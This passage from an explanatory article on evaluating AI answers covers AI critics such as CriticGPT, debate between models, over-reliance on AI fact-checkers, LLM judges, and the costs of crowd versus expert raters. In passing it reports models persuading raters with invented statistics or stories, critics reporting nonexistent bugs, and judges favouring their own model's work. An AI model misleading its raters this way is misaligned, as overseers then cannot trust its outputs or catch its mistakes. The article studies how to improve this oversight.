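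The help only slightly lowered the share of raters' criticisms that were valid, from 73% to about 71%. But raters made more criticisms in total with help, so they also made more invalid ones.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried using criticisms to help raters make pairwise comparisons. They measured each rater's accuracy against the combined verdict of five others. Criticisms written by people made raters significantly more accurate, but model-written ones gave only small gains that could have been due to chance. Finding flaws is a different task from choosing the better answer, so helping raters find flaws may not improve preference data much.

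McAleese and colleagues tried the same idea with a stronger model, CriticGPT, and harder material. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a program that was meant to open files only from the directory "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's location began with those characters, and CriticGPT identified that an attacker could get round this check with a similarly named directory. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors who reviewed the programs without help, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

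CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group, and contractors may have believed some flaws that it invented. But it suggests that ordinary ratings miss many problems that a second rater would miss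 too.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better model. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones.

#### Debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether people can judge answers about a text they haven't read. They used stories and questions from QuALITY, with two possible answers per question. In a debate, two models that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

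Judges who could not read the story were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing from a single model, and 60% with no help. In tests with LLM judges, accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive but fell when a single model was more persuasive. In a debate, the opposing side can expose a persuasive model's mistakes, which no one does when judges hear from only one model.

The judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. Dropping verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those, which implies they were right on about 77% of the rest. A developer could send the dropped questions to someone with more time.

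These results depend heavily on a tool that checked every quotation against the story and marked the exact matches. Without it, Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could make up a story in which its answer was right. The tool would have exposed the invented statistics that convinced Wen and colleagues' rater, but many real questions have no single text to check against. The judges could also follow the arguments and lacked only information. Debate might have helped less if they had been unable to follow them, as a novice might be in a dispute over quantum chemistry.

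Debate also takes a lot of time. The study used more than 1,000 hours of judges' time for 6,476 judgments, or at least nine minutes each on average. The researchers kept only 21 of the 30 judges they had recruited.

#### Over-reliance

Help from AI can make people's judgements worse if they accept its mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Raters from Prolific searched the web and decided whether each sentence was accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

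The researchers then ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that gave the same verdict as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

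Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when raters could see the evidence the AI had found but not its conclusion. Showing them its verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on it too much. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped making a difference, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

A later study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller gains across a wider range of tasks. It recruited over 420 people to answer questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. Dividing the questions between people and GPT-5-mini gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were.

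Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was especially unsure. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, it rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been chance. The participants had mostly learned to agree with the model when it was right, which doesn't help a developer who needs human raters to catch its mistakes.

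### Replacing the rater

No rater is needed when a program can check the answer. Saunders and colleagues used several such tasks to study their models' criticisms. One was to alphabetize a list of words, where a few lines of code can find any missing word or misplaced pair. Another was a logic puzzle whose solutions can be hard to find but are quick to check. Software can also verify every step of a mathematical proof if it is written in a formal language.

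These checks are cheap and fast, and confident prose doesn't affect their results, but they cover only what someone has specified. A test of the "/safedir" program might confirm that it opens a file in that directory and refuses one in "/private". The faulty program would pass, because the test never tries "/safedir2". A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. Comparing a final answer with a known solution doesn't show whether the explanation makes sense, and no program can verify that a condolence letter is kind.

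LLM judges can assess a wider range of answers. In the empathy study, an LLM agreed with the experts much more closely than the crowd did, with a median kappa of 0.60. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, close to the 70.8% agreement among the experts themselves. The grader agreed with experts less often on the output of capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

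Other researchers have since used LLM judges in place of experts on GDPval tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that three small models from different companies gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time, though judges that agree can still share mistakes. An LLM judge can also only predict, not settle, what users enjoy or whose values should count when people disagree, and checking its predictions takes new ratings from people.

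### One budget, spent two ways

Suppose a developer has $8,600 to estimate how often a new model's answers are better than an old one's. Crowdworkers who earn $15 an hour and make 25 judgments an hour, about the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters, cost 60 cents per rating. Experts cost $86 per rating, as in GDPval. The developer can buy 14,333 crowd ratings or 100 expert ratings, each on a different prompt.

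We can assume that crowdworkers are wrong 25% of the time, as Jain and colleagues found for individual raters, and that experts are wrong 18% of the time, the error rate at which two experts with independent errors would agree on about 70.8% of comparisons. This example is only an illustration, because the figures come from different tasks and crowdworkers would probably do much worse on GDPval's tasks.

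If all the errors are random, the crowd is far better value. Corrected for the known error rates, its estimate of the win rate has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 15 for the experts' estimate.

Now suppose the errors favour one model, as in the earlier example, because the new model writes more confidently but is better on only 45% of prompts. Crowdworkers wrongly choose it on 34% of the prompts it should lose and wrongly reject it on 14% of those it should win. They are wrong 25% of the time overall, as before, but they give the new model a win rate of 57.4%. Correcting this as if the errors were random raises the estimate to 64.8%, almost 20 points too high. The experts' estimate would be too imprecise to show which model was better, but the developer would know it was imprecise.

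An estimate based on 100 expert ratings is typically off by about 8 points (one standard deviation). Experts are therefore the better choice if shared mistakes shift the crowd's corrected estimate by more than that. This threshold falls as the budget grows, because more expert ratings give a more precise estimate.

| Budget | Crowd ratings | Expert ratings | Experts give the better estimate if the crowd's bias exceeds |
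|---|---|---|---|
| $860 | 1,433 | 10 | 25 points |
| $8,600 | 14,333 | 100 | 8 points |
| $86,000 | 143,333 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |

The table assumes that the experts' own errors are random, which was not true of the psychiatrists who disagreed about suicide and self-harm.

The developer can find out how biased the crowd is by hiding gold items among the real ones. Let a be the share of prompts on which raters wrongly choose the new model when it should lose, and b the share on which they wrongly reject it when it should win. Then:

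True win rate = (observed win rate - a) / (1 - a - b)

In the example, this gives the correct value, (0.574 - 0.34) / 0.52 = 0.45. With 200 gold items of each kind, the margin of error would be about 8 points, roughly half that of the 100 expert ratings. The 400 extra ratings would cost $240. Preparing the items would cost far more, but the developer could reuse them as long as they stayed secret and still resembled the mistakes that new models make.

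### What a study should report

Readers can't judge the reliability of ratings without knowing how the researchers collected them, and Harvey and colleagues note that many papers don't describe the process at all. A study that relies on human ratings should report at least the following:

- How many people rated, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and what they knew about the subject. The word "expert" isn't enough.
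- The instructions and training that raters received, how the researchers screened them, and how many applicants failed.
- The median time per rating, not just the average, and the length of the material.
- Whether raters could search the web or use AI, and exactly what any AI assistant showed them.
- Agreement between raters on each quality, both as a percentage and corrected for chance, along with the number of ties and abstentions.
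- Accuracy on gold items, and who established the gold labels. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted and the share of right answers they rejected should be separate figures for each model.
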